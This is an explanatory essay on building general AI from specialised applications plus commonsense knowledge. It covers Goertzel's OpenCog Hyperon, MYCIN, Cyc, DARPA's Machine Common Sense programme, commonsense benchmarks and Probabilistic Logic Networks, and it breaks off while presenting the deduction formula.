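# Specialised AI Applications Plus Common Sense as a Route to General Intelligence

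## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that can handle the range of tasks humans can, including tasks that nobody built or trained it for. One proposed route to AGI is to first build separate systems for separate fields, such as one that draws inferences from biomedical data and one that runs a robot in a care home. Developers would then combine these systems with the general knowledge of the world that nearly every adult has. The best-known advocate of this route is Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who has worked on AGI for more than three decades. He leads SingularityNET, a decentralised network for AI services, and OpenCog, an open-source AGI project whose current version is OpenCog Hyperon.

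The idea's precursors in the 1980s were expert systems, which drew conclusions in one field from rules that programmers wrote with human experts, and the first large databases of everyday facts. The idea also grew out of an earlier disappointment. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) recount in *OpenCog Hyperon* that the founders of AI set out in the mid-twentieth century to build machines with human-level general intelligence. When this proved harder than they had expected, most of the field turned to programs for particular tasks.

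### The basic terms

A specialised system, or narrow AI, does one kind of task and cannot move to another unless someone rebuilds or retrains it. A robot vacuum cleaner is an everyday example. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, a podcast interview about his 2022 essay on routes to AGI, Goertzel gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. He said it did badly on "floppy" proteins, whose shape depends on the chemicals around them, and would keep doing badly until someone gave it more data or changed the algorithm. A person who was good at protein folding would still try to work out how the unfamiliar molecule folds.

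A common illustration of AGI is a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, in which a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Beyond such examples, there is little agreement on what the term means. OpenAI's charter reserves it for systems that work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most of the jobs that have economic value. Hanna and Bender (2025) object in *The Myth of AGI* that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. Goertzel also calls the term imprecise. In the early 1990s he defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, but he later came to doubt that a crisp definition was necessary. By his earlier definition, narrow and general systems differ in degree, because narrow systems pursue simpler goals in environments that people have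 simplified in advance.

The vagueness now has consequences. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists. (Goertzel heads the AGI Society, so it is not a disinterested referee.)

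Commonsense knowledge is what nearly every adult knows about objects, people and everyday events but seldom states, such as that a full cup spills if you turn it over, or that someone who has just fallen may not want to chat. On the podcast, Goertzel illustrated its absence with a neural network that had to get a large table through a small door. It suggested using a table saw, apparently interpreting this as a saw that cuts tables, when it is actually a bench with a blade sticking up through it. The network's training text probably included carpentry manuals that explained this, so Goertzel thought the fault lay in how the network used that text. He was talking about models of the GPT-3 generation.

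A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The chatbot on a phone runs on one. Language models are one kind of general model, a large network that learns from broad data and can then be used for many tasks. Developers usually train general models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from broad data, without a particular task in mind. In fine-tuning, which is shorter, developers train it further for one job. For example, a shop might fine-tune a model on its old correspondence so that it answers complaints in the shop's style.

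Systems made this way acquire breadth first and specialise afterwards. The route that starts from specialised applications reverses this order, although the projects now following it also use language models.

### The proposal, step by step

1. Build systems that are useful in separate domains. Each has to earn its keep there, whether or not AGI ever comes of it.
2. Put them on shared software. In OpenCog and Hyperon this is the Atomspace, a common graph that holds facts, programs and links to neural networks.
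3. Add general commonsense knowledge, which a system for gene data or for hospital corridors does not need to contain in order to do its narrow job passably.
4. Expect the whole to be more general than its parts.

Under this proposal, applications would share their reasoning as well as the machines they run on. In an interview with DL Research, *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel contrasts programs that only call one another with programs that share the intermediate state of their reasoning. If a biomedical program has partly worked out why a drug makes people dizzy, a care robot using the same knowledge store could in principle use that unfinished inference. The longevity project Rejuve.AI describes such an arrangement for its own field in *OpenCog Hyperon AGI Engine*, where a "Bio-Atomspace" gathers knowledge from many biological databases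 and several methods of learning and inference work on it together.

The proposal depends on the prediction in step 4. Without it, the earlier steps yield some useful programs that share a database. Goertzel bases the prediction on what he calls cognitive synergy, the claim that different learning and reasoning methods become generally intelligent only by working closely together and helping one another. Goertzel and colleagues trace the idea to the human brain. On their account, when the brain gets stuck on a problem, it translates the problem from one kind of memory into another, which lets it use a different kind of learning. The proposal also needs knowledge of one domain to be of some help in others, and this does not follow from a claim about methods. Even if cognitive synergy is real, for example, knowing about fruit flies may not make a robot a better companion.

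A case discussed by the AGI Society shows how much joining the systems matters. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Independent scrutiny was still to come when the society wrote. The society warns against crediting Astra with the whole achievement, because abilities that several systems show between them are not necessarily abilities of any one. For the same reason, a biomedical program and a robot should not be credited with each other's abilities just because they have the same owner.

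### From Webmind to Hyperon

Goertzel and colleagues reproduce his account of coming to AI as a teenager in the 1970s and 1980s, when programs made of hand-written rules dominated the field. He had nothing against logic, but typing in all the knowledge a humanlike mind needs seemed absurd to him. He was impressed, though, by how well narrow programs worked. A computer of very modest power could beat him at checkers, and simple algorithms could also do other tasks that seem to demand general intelligence in people. He recalls that he could see why some researchers suspected human intelligence was itself "a grab bag of narrow tricks" that evolution had collected.

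He did not settle for that view. His first large system, Webmind, was designed in the late 1990s to run many pattern-recognising agents across the internet, but the technology of the time could not support it. In its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, separate processes for logic, program learning and attention all worked on one central store, the Atomspace. Novamente found limited practical use in language processing and signal analysis. In 2008 the team released large parts of it as OpenCog. Developers later connected OpenCog to neural networks and found the combination slow, which was one reason for the almost complete rewrite that became Hyperon.

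Applications appear throughout this history, but their role in the plan changes from one statement to the next. In the slides for one of his talks, Goertzel predicted an artificial scientist made up of a childlike AGI that had common sense and several programs specific to particular sciences. The childlike AGI would provide the generality, and the science programs would provide the expertise. In a 2020 interview, he described nursing robots and the analysis of longevity data as work that could start at once and be upgraded later by a common AGI engine.

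By 2023 the list of applications had grown long. Goertzel and colleagues name an assistant that plays Minecraft, a rewritable memory for the language models behind the humanoid robots Grace and Sophia, and a scheme for steering image generators. Probabilistic Logic Networks, OpenCog's method for reasoning with uncertain premises, were to replace the Rejuve project's statistical model for estimating a person's biological age, and to help find out which longevity factors in long-lived flies carry over to humans. Goertzel and colleagues close with the proposal in its broadest form, writing that it is at least plausible that a large Hyperon system could reach human-level general intelligence by learning in a suitable variety of application areas. They see an opportunity to do this in three to ten years, but concede that Hyperon at the time lacked many abilities of an ordinary one-year-old.

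The programme has kept this shape since. The subtitle of Goertzel's *OpenCog Hyperon* (2025), a paper for that year's AGI conference in Reykjavik, calls the system "a practical path" to AGI. A longer white paper followed late in the year. MEXC's news item on it, *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025), lists pilots in game AI, bioinformatics, mathematical tools and social robotics, and describes a move from separate AI components to a single cognitive system. According to a second-hand summary, Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, the design also includes a mechanism named TransWeave to govern transfer, the improvement on one task that comes from learning another. If TransWeave works, it would provide what the proposal most needs, a way to use what is learned in one domain in the next.

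### What are the applications for?

There are two ways to read all this, and Goertzel's statements support both.

On the component reading, the applications become parts of the AGI. The artificial scientist is the clearest example, since its science programs keep working inside the larger mind. On a smaller scale, Goertzel and colleagues suggest that a Hyperon system could have a "brain lobe", a language model fine-tuned to imitate commonsense moral judgement, and consult it before acting.

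On the support reading, the applications stay outside the AGI and help the people building it by providing money, data and places to try things out. Goertzel and colleagues say that commercial projects pay for developers and machine time. They also used a database of fruit-fly biology as an early test case for the distributed version of the Atomspace, and they regard humanoid robots as a demanding but ideal use for that version, because a robot has to combine sensing, language and movement. Their co-author Robert Werko, of the company TrueAGI, says that customers want security, compliance and an easy start, and that working on these can draw a team away from research, even if sturdier software helps the research later.

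The support reading also partly explains the choice of fields. Goertzel believes early AGI systems will lean towards compassion if their first jobs are compassionate ones, such as healthcare and education. He offers this as an intuition, without experimental evidence.

Most of the concrete plans fit the support reading better. When Probabilistic Logic Networks take over the estimate of biological age, or a common engine upgrades the nursing robot, the general system improves the application. The component reading also requires applications to contribute to the general system. OpenCog's maintainers, in their project list on GitHub, place the genomics system that Rejuve uses among promising but immature projects that have not taken off, which fits poorly with the idea that it is a working part of a future mind. The hope expressed in the 2023 paper that Hyperon will learn from its applications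 falls somewhere between the two readings, since a system could keep what it learned in a hospital without keeping the hospital software.

The test of success depends on whether the applications are read as components or only as support. Components should show transfer, meaning that work on ageing should make the care robot measurably better at something, or the reverse. If the applications are only support, their money and lessons need only reach the research and help the common engine improve faster. In that case, a profitable nursing robot would help the project's finances but provide little evidence about general intelligence.

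Goertzel does not think, on either reading, that narrow methods become general just by growing. He and his co-authors write that "simplistic cognitive architectures" will not produce human-level AGI, and they include language models and anything centred on them in that category. He was a little milder on the Jim Rutt Show, where he said that deep neural networks could be a significant component of an AGI, but that they store vast catalogues of particular patterns, whereas general intelligence needs concise abstractions. He granted that a narrow system might master any given familiar task with enough data and computing power. The test of general intelligence would then be how a system handles something that has not been done a million times before.

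Goertzel said this in 2022, and later evidence counts against him. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places a program in unfamiliar environments, where it must work out the goals without instructions. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. On 96 per cent of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. The benchmark's makers warn that even a full score does not prove AGI, but learning quickly in unfamiliar environments is very close to what Goertzel said such networks lacked.

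The proposal has rivals, and its own advocate draws on more than one approach. Some researchers want to start with a complete, general architecture for a mind and add applications later, and Hyperon's core is a design of that kind. The large AI companies train general models on ever more data with ever more computing power, then specialise them. Others would keep specialised systems separate and let them trade services in a network, so that any generality belongs to the network as a whole. UX Magazine's *decentralized ai is the future* describes Goertzel's approach in nearly those terms, as an "ecology of specialists" that can negotiate their objectives with one another.

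## Why do specialised systems need common sense, and where can they get it?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had argued since 1958 that programs would need common sense. By the early 1980s, expert systems were doing impressive work in their own fields without it. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) described what he thought they still lacked. He called them "brittle" because they were difficult to extend beyond their designers' original scope and usually gave no warning when a case fell outside it.

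His main example was MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN had several hundred rules, each with a pattern and an action. The program compared the pattern with the facts it had so far and carried out the action if they matched. A simplified rule might read: if the bacterium is rod-shaped and does not hold a certain stain, and the patient's immune system is weak, then there is some evidence that the bacterium is *Pseudomonas*.

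The program ran these rules backwards. It started from the question of what to prescribe and selected the rules whose conclusions would help answer it. Those rules required further facts, such as the identity of the bacterium. MYCIN used other rules to infer the missing facts where it could, and otherwise prompted the doctor for them. A consultation therefore worked back from the treatment to laboratory results and symptoms.

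Each rule also had a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of its evidence. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Rules of strength 0.6 and 0.5 together gave 0.8, because the second rule closed half of the remaining gap to 1.

McCarthy reports that MYCIN, used as its designers intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as specialists in bacterial disease working under the same conditions. But no one had put it into routine use, and the experts McCarthy consulted gave him different reasons. Some worried about keeping it up to date. Doctors had come to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and the program returned "unrecognized response" when given a bacterium outside its list. Others thought it was far from usable because it couldn't detect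 its own limits.

McCarthy illustrated this second worry with cholera. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended.

McCarthy traced such failures to the limits of what MYCIN could represent. The program could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness, death, doctors or hospitals. In an important sense it did not represent patients either, because it stored facts about the current patient but could not compare one patient with another. That would also have made it hard to modify MYCIN to learn from its cases.

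The treatment of cholera is medical knowledge, and a single extra rule about fluids would have fixed this case. But that rule would not have helped with the next one, because nothing in MYCIN represented the fact that people take medicine to stay alive. McCarthy gave other examples of what a more advanced MYCIN might have to consider. For instance, a patient may refuse a foul-tasting medicine unless someone convinces him that he needs it.

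McCarthy did not think that every expert system needed common sense. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood the program's limits. A physician who read its advice on cholera would know that the diarrhoea also needed treatment, and would look that up elsewhere. This works only if a person checks the program's advice before it is applied to the patient, and a robot acting on its own in a care home has no one to do that.

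### Falling back on general knowledge

Three years after McCarthy's lecture, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum developed his complaint into a theory. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, and Lenat had recently begun a project to give computers common sense. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) starts from what they called the Knowledge Principle, which says that a program must know a great deal about the world it operates in if it is to perform a complex task well. Taken alone, this principle is an argument for specialised systems.

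Lenat and Feigenbaum then proposed the Breadth Hypothesis, which is that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations also requires the ability to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.

The cholera case shows how falling back might work. A doctor who had never seen cholera and had no special rule for it could still reason from general physiology that a body cannot keep working after losing litres of water. Someone with no medical training might reason that a person losing that much fluid needs to drink. Each step back to more general knowledge gives vaguer advice, but in this case even the vaguest is better than MYCIN's. Lenat's own example of analogy was a stuck doctor who thinks of the infection as an enemy army, which might suggest cutting off its supplies.

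The Breadth Hypothesis is a direct precursor of Goertzel's current proposal. Its first half gives a reason to build specialised systems on common sense, and its second half predicts that one speciality can help another, as work on ageing would have to do to improve a care robot. Lenat and Feigenbaum presented it as a hypothesis and insisted that researchers test such ideas by experiment on large problems, as Lenat did with this one for the rest of his career.

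### Writing it down: Cyc

Cyc began in 1984 as an attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand in a form that a computer could reason with. Lenat (1995) explained that the work was done by hand because a program needs common sense to understand language, and needs to understand language before it can learn common sense from books. For example, Japanese has no single word for liquid water, so to translate a sentence about someone pouring water into her teacup, a translator has to know that water for tea is hot. Lenat wrote that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows, so his solution was to "prime the pump" with a million handwritten axioms, after which the program could begin to learn for itself.

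An axiom, or assertion, in Cyc is usually a general truth. A column in Cognitive World gives two examples: the owner of a thing also owns every part of it, and people who discover who stole from them tend to be angry with the thief. In logical form, the first is "if *owns*(*x*, *y*) and *part-of*(*z*, *y*), then *owns*(*x*, *z*)". If a program is told that Fred owns a bicycle, that the front wheel is part of it, and that Fred has discovered who stole the wheel, it can chain the two assertions and conclude that Fred is probably angry with the thief. Because neither assertion is specific to bicycles, a modest number of such general statements can cover a very large number of situations.

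Most everyday truths have exceptions, or hold only from a certain point of view. Cyc deals with this by dividing its knowledge into a hierarchy of contexts called microtheories. Astronomy and topography, for example, treat the shape of the Earth differently, and a system can keep both treatments if it reasons within one at a time. A general-purpose logic program would be too slow at drawing conclusions from millions of assertions. By 2019 Cyc had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules to speed this up, according to *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021).

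Building Cyc turned out to be an enormous task. Cognitive World put Cyc at 15 million items and contrasted this with the 70 billion facts behind Google's search bar, most of which are specific rather than general. A later outside estimate put the whole effort at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars.

Cyc did find uses, including one in medicine. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, often had questions about past patients that only a database specialist could turn into a working query. In the late 2000s the clinic and Lenat's company, Cycorp, built a program that let the researchers type their questions in English. Cyc translated each question into fragments of logic with gaps, then used medical knowledge and common sense to rule out nonsensical ways of joining them. Often only one way remained, and the program ran the resulting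 query against the clinic's records. Lenat and his colleagues reported in 2010 that they had enlarged Cyc by only about 2 per cent to do this, and that the clinic reran 275 queries every quarter to produce quality figures for a surgeons' society.

This is close to the proposed arrangement, in which a specialised application draws on a general store of everyday knowledge. The small addition is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the other 98 per cent the queries used. The system also used common sense for a fairly modest task, working out what a doctor meant, and a person still read the answers.

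Opinions of Cyc differ mainly over whether it needed more time or a different approach. Its defenders point to the generality of its assertions and to reasoning that a person can inspect line by line. David Gunning, who later set up a programme on common sense at the US defence research agency DARPA, was impressed by how much ground it covered. But in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) concluded that Cyc had not become a generally useful source of common sense, mainly because its symbols are black or white and never quite match the human concepts they stand for. Questions in ordinary English never quite match the symbols either, and developers always have to adapt the general knowledge to each application, which makes it hard to add common sense to many specialised systems with little effort.

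Other researchers blame the licence. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) note in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that Cycorp restricted access to the full system and that the open version contained only a small fraction of it, so no community of outside developers could form. They think researchers have still not settled a question Lenat asked in 1995, about how far a user would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked everyday knowledge. Yet they list machine translation, speech understanding and grammar checking among the original uses for Cyc that have advanced greatly, with much of the credit going to neural networks, so in these fields at least, users got a very long way without Cyc.

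### Learning it as an infant does

Infants acquire a good deal of common sense before they can talk, without reading any axioms. In 2018 DARPA invited proposals for Machine Common Sense, a four-year programme that would try to copy this. DARPA's *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018) describes two tracks, one that would learn from experience like a child and another that would learn by reading the web "like a research librarian". The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss also favours a child-style curriculum for a general system. DARPA hoped that reusable common sense would let AI systems enter new domains without large amounts of special training, which is also the third step of Goertzel's route.

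The child track concentrated on what infants come to understand in their first eighteen months about objects, places, and agents, which are things that act on their own towards goals. Gunning lists three principles for objects: they hold together, they move along continuous paths, and they move only when something touches them. Babies look longer at a scene that breaks one of these principles, such as one in which a toy seems to pass through a wall, and psychologists use looking time to measure surprise. Researchers can test a computer model in the same way if it produces a number for how unexpected each event is.

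DARPA planned to test the models at three levels. The easiest was prediction, as with the toy and the wall. The second required a model to learn the properties of a new object, agent or place, and the hardest required it to solve a problem. By the end of the fourth year, DARPA wanted the models to match infants on 80 per cent of the milestones for prediction, 80 per cent for learning about objects, 50 per cent for learning about agents and places, and 50 per cent for problem solving. Separate teams built the models and the tests. Moore, Oakes and Romero (2022), who worked on the tests, describe the goal as an AI with the common sense of an infant who cannot yet speak.

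The results DARPA (2022) publicised were about robot bodies. A four-legged robot from Berkeley learned in simulation to adjust its gait, then walked without a camera over real terrain, including slippery steps covered in leaves. Cassie, a two-legged robot, learned to walk on a treadmill with loads that shifted or sloshed. Before this training, it had fallen over immediately. A robot hand from the University of Utah grasped unfamiliar objects with more than 93 per cent success, compared with 78 per cent for existing methods.

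DARPA described what Cassie had learned as commonsense behaviour, which is a loose use of the term. Keeping one's balance with a sloshing bucket is a skill, and infants need similar ones, but it falls short of understanding that a hidden toy still exists or that a person wants something. The announcement includes no scores on the infant milestones.

An experiment of the kind DARPA had in mind shows how hard the milestones were for neural networks of that period. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed 11-month-old babies short animations over Zoom in which a simple shape moved around a grid. In one task, the shape repeatedly went to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swapped places. The babies looked longer when the shape went to the other object, which suggests they expected it to want the object and not the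 location. They also looked longer when a shape that had been taking short routes took a needlessly long one.

Stojnić and colleagues also tested three neural networks on the same animations, after the networks had been trained on thousands of similar ones. One network predicted that the shape would return to the old location, and the other two made no clear prediction. All three predicted that an efficient shape would stay efficient, even more strongly than the babies did. The researchers then measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the babies' across all six tasks. The distances were between 0.30 and 0.49, while a hypothetical model that was never surprised would have been closer to the babies, at 0.14.

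This is weaker evidence against machines than it sounds. The babies showed no clear expectation in four of the six tasks, which is why a model without surprise could come so close to their results. The networks were also small and trained only on the animations. Still, they did very well on their training tasks and failed when a test combined familiar elements in a new way. This is the brittleness that McCarthy described, but in a system with no handwritten rules.

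David Moore, one of the psychologists who designed the tests, later gave a talk, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, which he called a post-mortem of the programme. According to the abstract, the talk would cover the weaknesses in current AI that the programme had exposed. By then the other track had exceeded its targets.

### Absorbing it from text

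Systems can learn common sense from text because people rely on it in almost every sentence, even though they seldom write it down. A language model will better predict the next word after "she dropped the glass on the stone floor and it" if it has learned that glasses usually break when they hit stone. Training on billions of sentences makes words like "shattered" more likely here without anyone having to state the rule, and the knowledge ends up spread across the network's numerical weights.

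DARPA's second track let teams use any method, including writing knowledge by hand, and tested them on five sets of everyday questions. The target was 50 per cent correct in the first year, rising to 80 per cent in the fourth. UNICORN, a model partly funded by the programme, passed the fourth-year target on the written questions in under two years. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reports 90.1 per cent on questions about physical objects and 83.2 per cent on questions about social situations. UNICORN was a general language model with 11 billion adjustable weights. Its developers trained it further on six commonsense tests at once, then on individual tests. It also scored 94 per cent on CycIC, Cycorp's own test.

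The same project also tested the simplest way of adding stored common sense to a language model. The researchers trained a smaller model to fill in missing entries from two large knowledge graphs of everyday facts, ConceptNet and ATOMIC, while it was also learning to answer questions. Using both graphs together helped very little. Accuracy on each of the six tests moved by one percentage point or less, and on three of them it fell slightly. Only the social test seemed to benefit, and its makers had used ATOMIC when they wrote it. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* suggests that the graph entries may have looked too different from the questions for the model to connect them, so better ways of combining the two may exist.

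Language models learned some things later than others. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) describes written versions of classic infant experiments for LaMDA, a Google language model of that time. The questions included whether a car still existed after it drove behind a curtain, and how many birds were behind the curtain after several had flown there one by one. On these tests of understanding objects and actions, LaMDA's answers were very different from those of young children. The results show how recent the present abilities are, but they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

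The best-known test of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge, is now obsolete. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. A typical item says that the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big, and asks what "it" refers to. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar alone does not settle the answer, so the test seemed to require knowledge about sizes and containers. In a 2016 competition the best program scored 58 per cent, not much better than guessing. By 2019 several language models with extra training on such sentences had scored above 90 per cent.

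Test makers responded with harder questions. SimpleBench hides easy everyday questions among distracting details. One question asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan after several minutes, and distracts from the melting with arithmetic about how many were added. A small group of ordinary people averaged about 84 per cent on the test. The best models scored about 42 per cent in late 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 76 per cent in November 2025. Several generations of models have come out since then.

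### When the answer has to be an action

Written tests of common sense no longer separate machines from people very clearly, but tests that require a robot to act on it still do. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated household tasks and tested five general robot controllers on them. Four were vision-language-action models, which take in images and an instruction and output movements. The fifth, DreamZero, belongs to a related family. None had been trained on the tasks.

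The tasks draw on the same infant psychology as DARPA's programme. In some, the robot has to pick up an object that is surrounded by clutter, hidden under something or shut in a drawer. Others test whether it grasps a hot pan by the handle, or stacks blocks with the larger ones at the bottom. In the last task, the robot watches two mugs drop, one of them over a ball, and has to lift the mug that covers the ball.

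| Task | Best success rate of any controller |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object by the suitable part | 26.6% |
| Pick up an object among clutter | 18.0% |
| Pick up an object from under a cover | 14.0% |
| Lift the mug that hides the ball | 0.3% |
| Stack blocks in order of size | 0.2% |
| Take an object out of a container | 0% |

These scores combine two kinds of failure, and some are weaker evidence about common sense than they seem. A robot that chose a mug at random and lifted it would succeed about half the time, so a score of 0.3 per cent means that the controllers were usually failing to lift either mug properly. Guru and colleagues attribute this result to the controllers' inability to use what they had seen earlier. They also left the drawer task out of their closer analysis because it was probably too different from anything in the robots' training.

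The robots' success rate fell by more than half when five or more other objects stood near the target, nearly always because they reached for the wrong object. With the hot pan and similar objects, they chose the correct part only about half the time, and more detailed instructions hardly helped. The five controllers failed in very similar ways despite their different designs. Guru and colleagues suspect the cause is the shared data used to fine-tune all five, which contains few cluttered scenes or hidden objects. If they are right, better data could be enough to fix the problem.

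A sixth system, a planner made of separate modules including a model that handles both images and language, succeeded nearly twice as often among clutter as the best general controller. It also got much worse as the clutter increased. This is weak evidence for joining specialised parts, at least for robots in late 2026, when builders already draw much of a robot's common sense from web data.

Guru and colleagues also tested several vision-language models, including Gemini 3.1, on judging from recordings of the clutter task whether the robot had succeeded or how it had failed. The models did poorly at this too, although judging a recording is easier than moving an arm. So controlling the robots' hands is not the only difficulty.

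### Does passing a test show common sense?

The people who set these tests have often refused to accept the results. Chaudhri and colleagues say that programs came to do well on the Winograd challenge without the explicit common sense it was supposed to test. They see this as a case of a general problem, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They point out that a program that does well on the bar exam is hardly fit to practise law.

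That complaint relies heavily on requiring common-sense knowledge to be explicit. Adults cannot state most of their own common sense either, and nobody concludes that they lack it. If a system keeps giving sensible answers to questions that its developers have never seen, it seems odd to deny it common sense because its knowledge isn't explicit. A pattern of passing tests but failing at closely related tasks would count against it. Language models used to show this pattern often but show it less now, and the clearest recent cases come from robots.

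Levesque had a different objection, which does not depend on the format. He and Ronald Brachman, both veterans of research on representing knowledge, define common sense as the ability to make "effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in reaching practical goals. By this definition, storing facts, such as that a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow, is not enough, however many there are. When people tell someone to use a little common sense, they want him to let what he knows affect what he does next.

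Brachman and Levesque applied this to Cyc. Lenat had shown that Cyc could draw complicated conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but he had chosen the question and knew what he wanted to do with the answer. The answer meant nothing to the program, and they called such a system a fancy calculator. They also observed that most of a person's day is routine, and that common sense takes over when something unusual interrupts it. If common sense fails too, slower and more careful thought can follow. They thought that AI research had never properly dealt with how a system should notice such moments.

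This was written in 2021, and part of it is now out of date. Language models now work as agents that pursue a goal over many steps and change their approach when something goes wrong. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with the picture of AI as a calculator that does nothing until someone presses a button.

For a system built from specialised parts, though, deciding when to consult common sense is as serious a problem as ever. Suppose a hospital connects a modern MYCIN to a language model. If asked directly whether two weeks of tetracycline is enough for a cholera patient, the language model would almost certainly answer that the patient needs fluids at once. But somebody or something has to ask. The prescribing program's rules have produced an answer and don't flag the case as unusual, so the patient could die even though the system contains the necessary common sense.

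### A proposal for a new shared resource

Some researchers believe that the field gave up on written knowledge too early. In 2025 more than 50 of them met at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Chaudhri and colleagues wrote up what they agreed on. They want a new public store of knowledge that people can examine and verify, and most of their plans are meant to avoid what went wrong with Cyc.

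The resource would be open-source, under a permissive licence, and managed by a nonprofit foundation. It would consist of many modules instead of one large structure, each with a record of where its knowledge came from and in which contexts it holds. An engineer who needed everyday knowledge about containers should be able to install a module as easily as other software. They want to follow the example of Hugging Face, the website where developers share neural networks, and credit its success partly to its focus on particular tasks. Language models would draft formal statements from ordinary text for people to check, which would do much of the work that used to fall to Cyc's staff.

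One of their reasons is that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic because people learn rules, and they cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT. This argument was weak by 2025 and is weaker now. Their argument about verification is better. A language model may well contain a fact a robot needs, but nobody can look it up, correct it or guarantee that the model will use it. This matters a good deal for income tax or drug doses. They also observe that robot builders who want everyday knowledge in explicit form still write it from scratch for each project, work that a shared store would save them.

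The workshop's "overwhelming consensus" that AI badly needs such a resource is less striking because many of those who signed the paper have spent their careers on representing knowledge. The paper is also a plan, and much work remains, by its own account, before it becomes a research programme. It proposes judging the store partly by whether applications perform better with it than without it. Cyc's supporters never settled that question in forty years, and the UNICORN experiment, which did measure the difference, found it was about one percentage point.

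## How can specialised knowledge and common sense be joined in one system?

In the hospital example, the system contained the right advice for the cholera patient, but nothing prompted the prescribing program to use it. Developers can join specialised knowledge to common sense in three main ways. They can keep all the knowledge in one graph, as Goertzel proposes. They can use a general model that calls specialised programs. Or they can train copies of a general model as specialists, then merge what the copies learned into a single model.

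### One graph for everything

OpenCog and Hyperon keep their knowledge in the Atomspace, a graph with nodes for things and concepts and links for the relations between them. Links in an ordinary knowledge graph join two nodes, but a link in the Atomspace can join any number of nodes, and it can also point to another link or to a whole region of the graph. In *Ben Goertzel* (2020), an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goertzel gave the example of rejecting a body of information with a single link to the region that contains it. A medical system could use such a link to mark everything one laboratory had reported as doubtful.

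Each process that works on the Atomspace graph reads from it and writes its results back, so a process that learns from data can use a conclusion from a logic process.

*Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Potapov, Belikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how a simple inference works. The graph contains one link meaning that a sparrow is a bird and another meaning that a bird is an animal. A rule consists of a pattern to look for, here "X is a Y, and Y is a Z", and a piece of graph to add, here "X is a Z". A program called the pattern matcher looks for every way of filling the blanks, finds sparrow, bird and animal, and adds a link from sparrow to animal. The rule isn't specific to birds, so it would work just as well on genes or furniture. A rule engine chains such steps, either forwards from known facts or backwards from a question, as MYCIN did.

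Nodes and links can also have truth values, which usually consist of two numbers. Strength is the estimated probability that a statement is true, and confidence is how much to trust that estimate. If one coin has landed heads twice in three tosses and another 2,000 times in 3,000, "this coin lands heads" has the same strength for both but much higher confidence for the second.

Two nodes can have both a logical link and an attention link between them. The attention link's weight reflects how useful it is to think of one thing when thinking of the other. Goertzel explained that the two kinds of link can guide each other, which is a small example of the cognitive synergy he hopes for. For instance, a strong attention link between "fall" and "blood-pressure tablet" can prompt the logic engine to check whether one causes the other.

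### A deduction from flies to people

Most useful inferences are uncertain, unlike the sparrow inference. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) provide formulas for calculating the truth value of a conclusion. An invented example, based on the planned work on longevity in flies and humans, shows how the central formula works.

Suppose researchers have a list of human genes whose counterparts in flies affect lifespan (set A). They want to know how likely a gene in A is to be one of the genes that influence human longevity (set C). They estimate that 80 per cent of the genes in A belong to a certain pathway (set B), which is a group of genes whose products work together on one job in the cell. They also estimate that 60 per cent of the genes in B influence human longevity. Of all the genes under study, 10 per cent are in B and 20 per cent are in C.

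PLN's deduction rule is:

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × (P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B))

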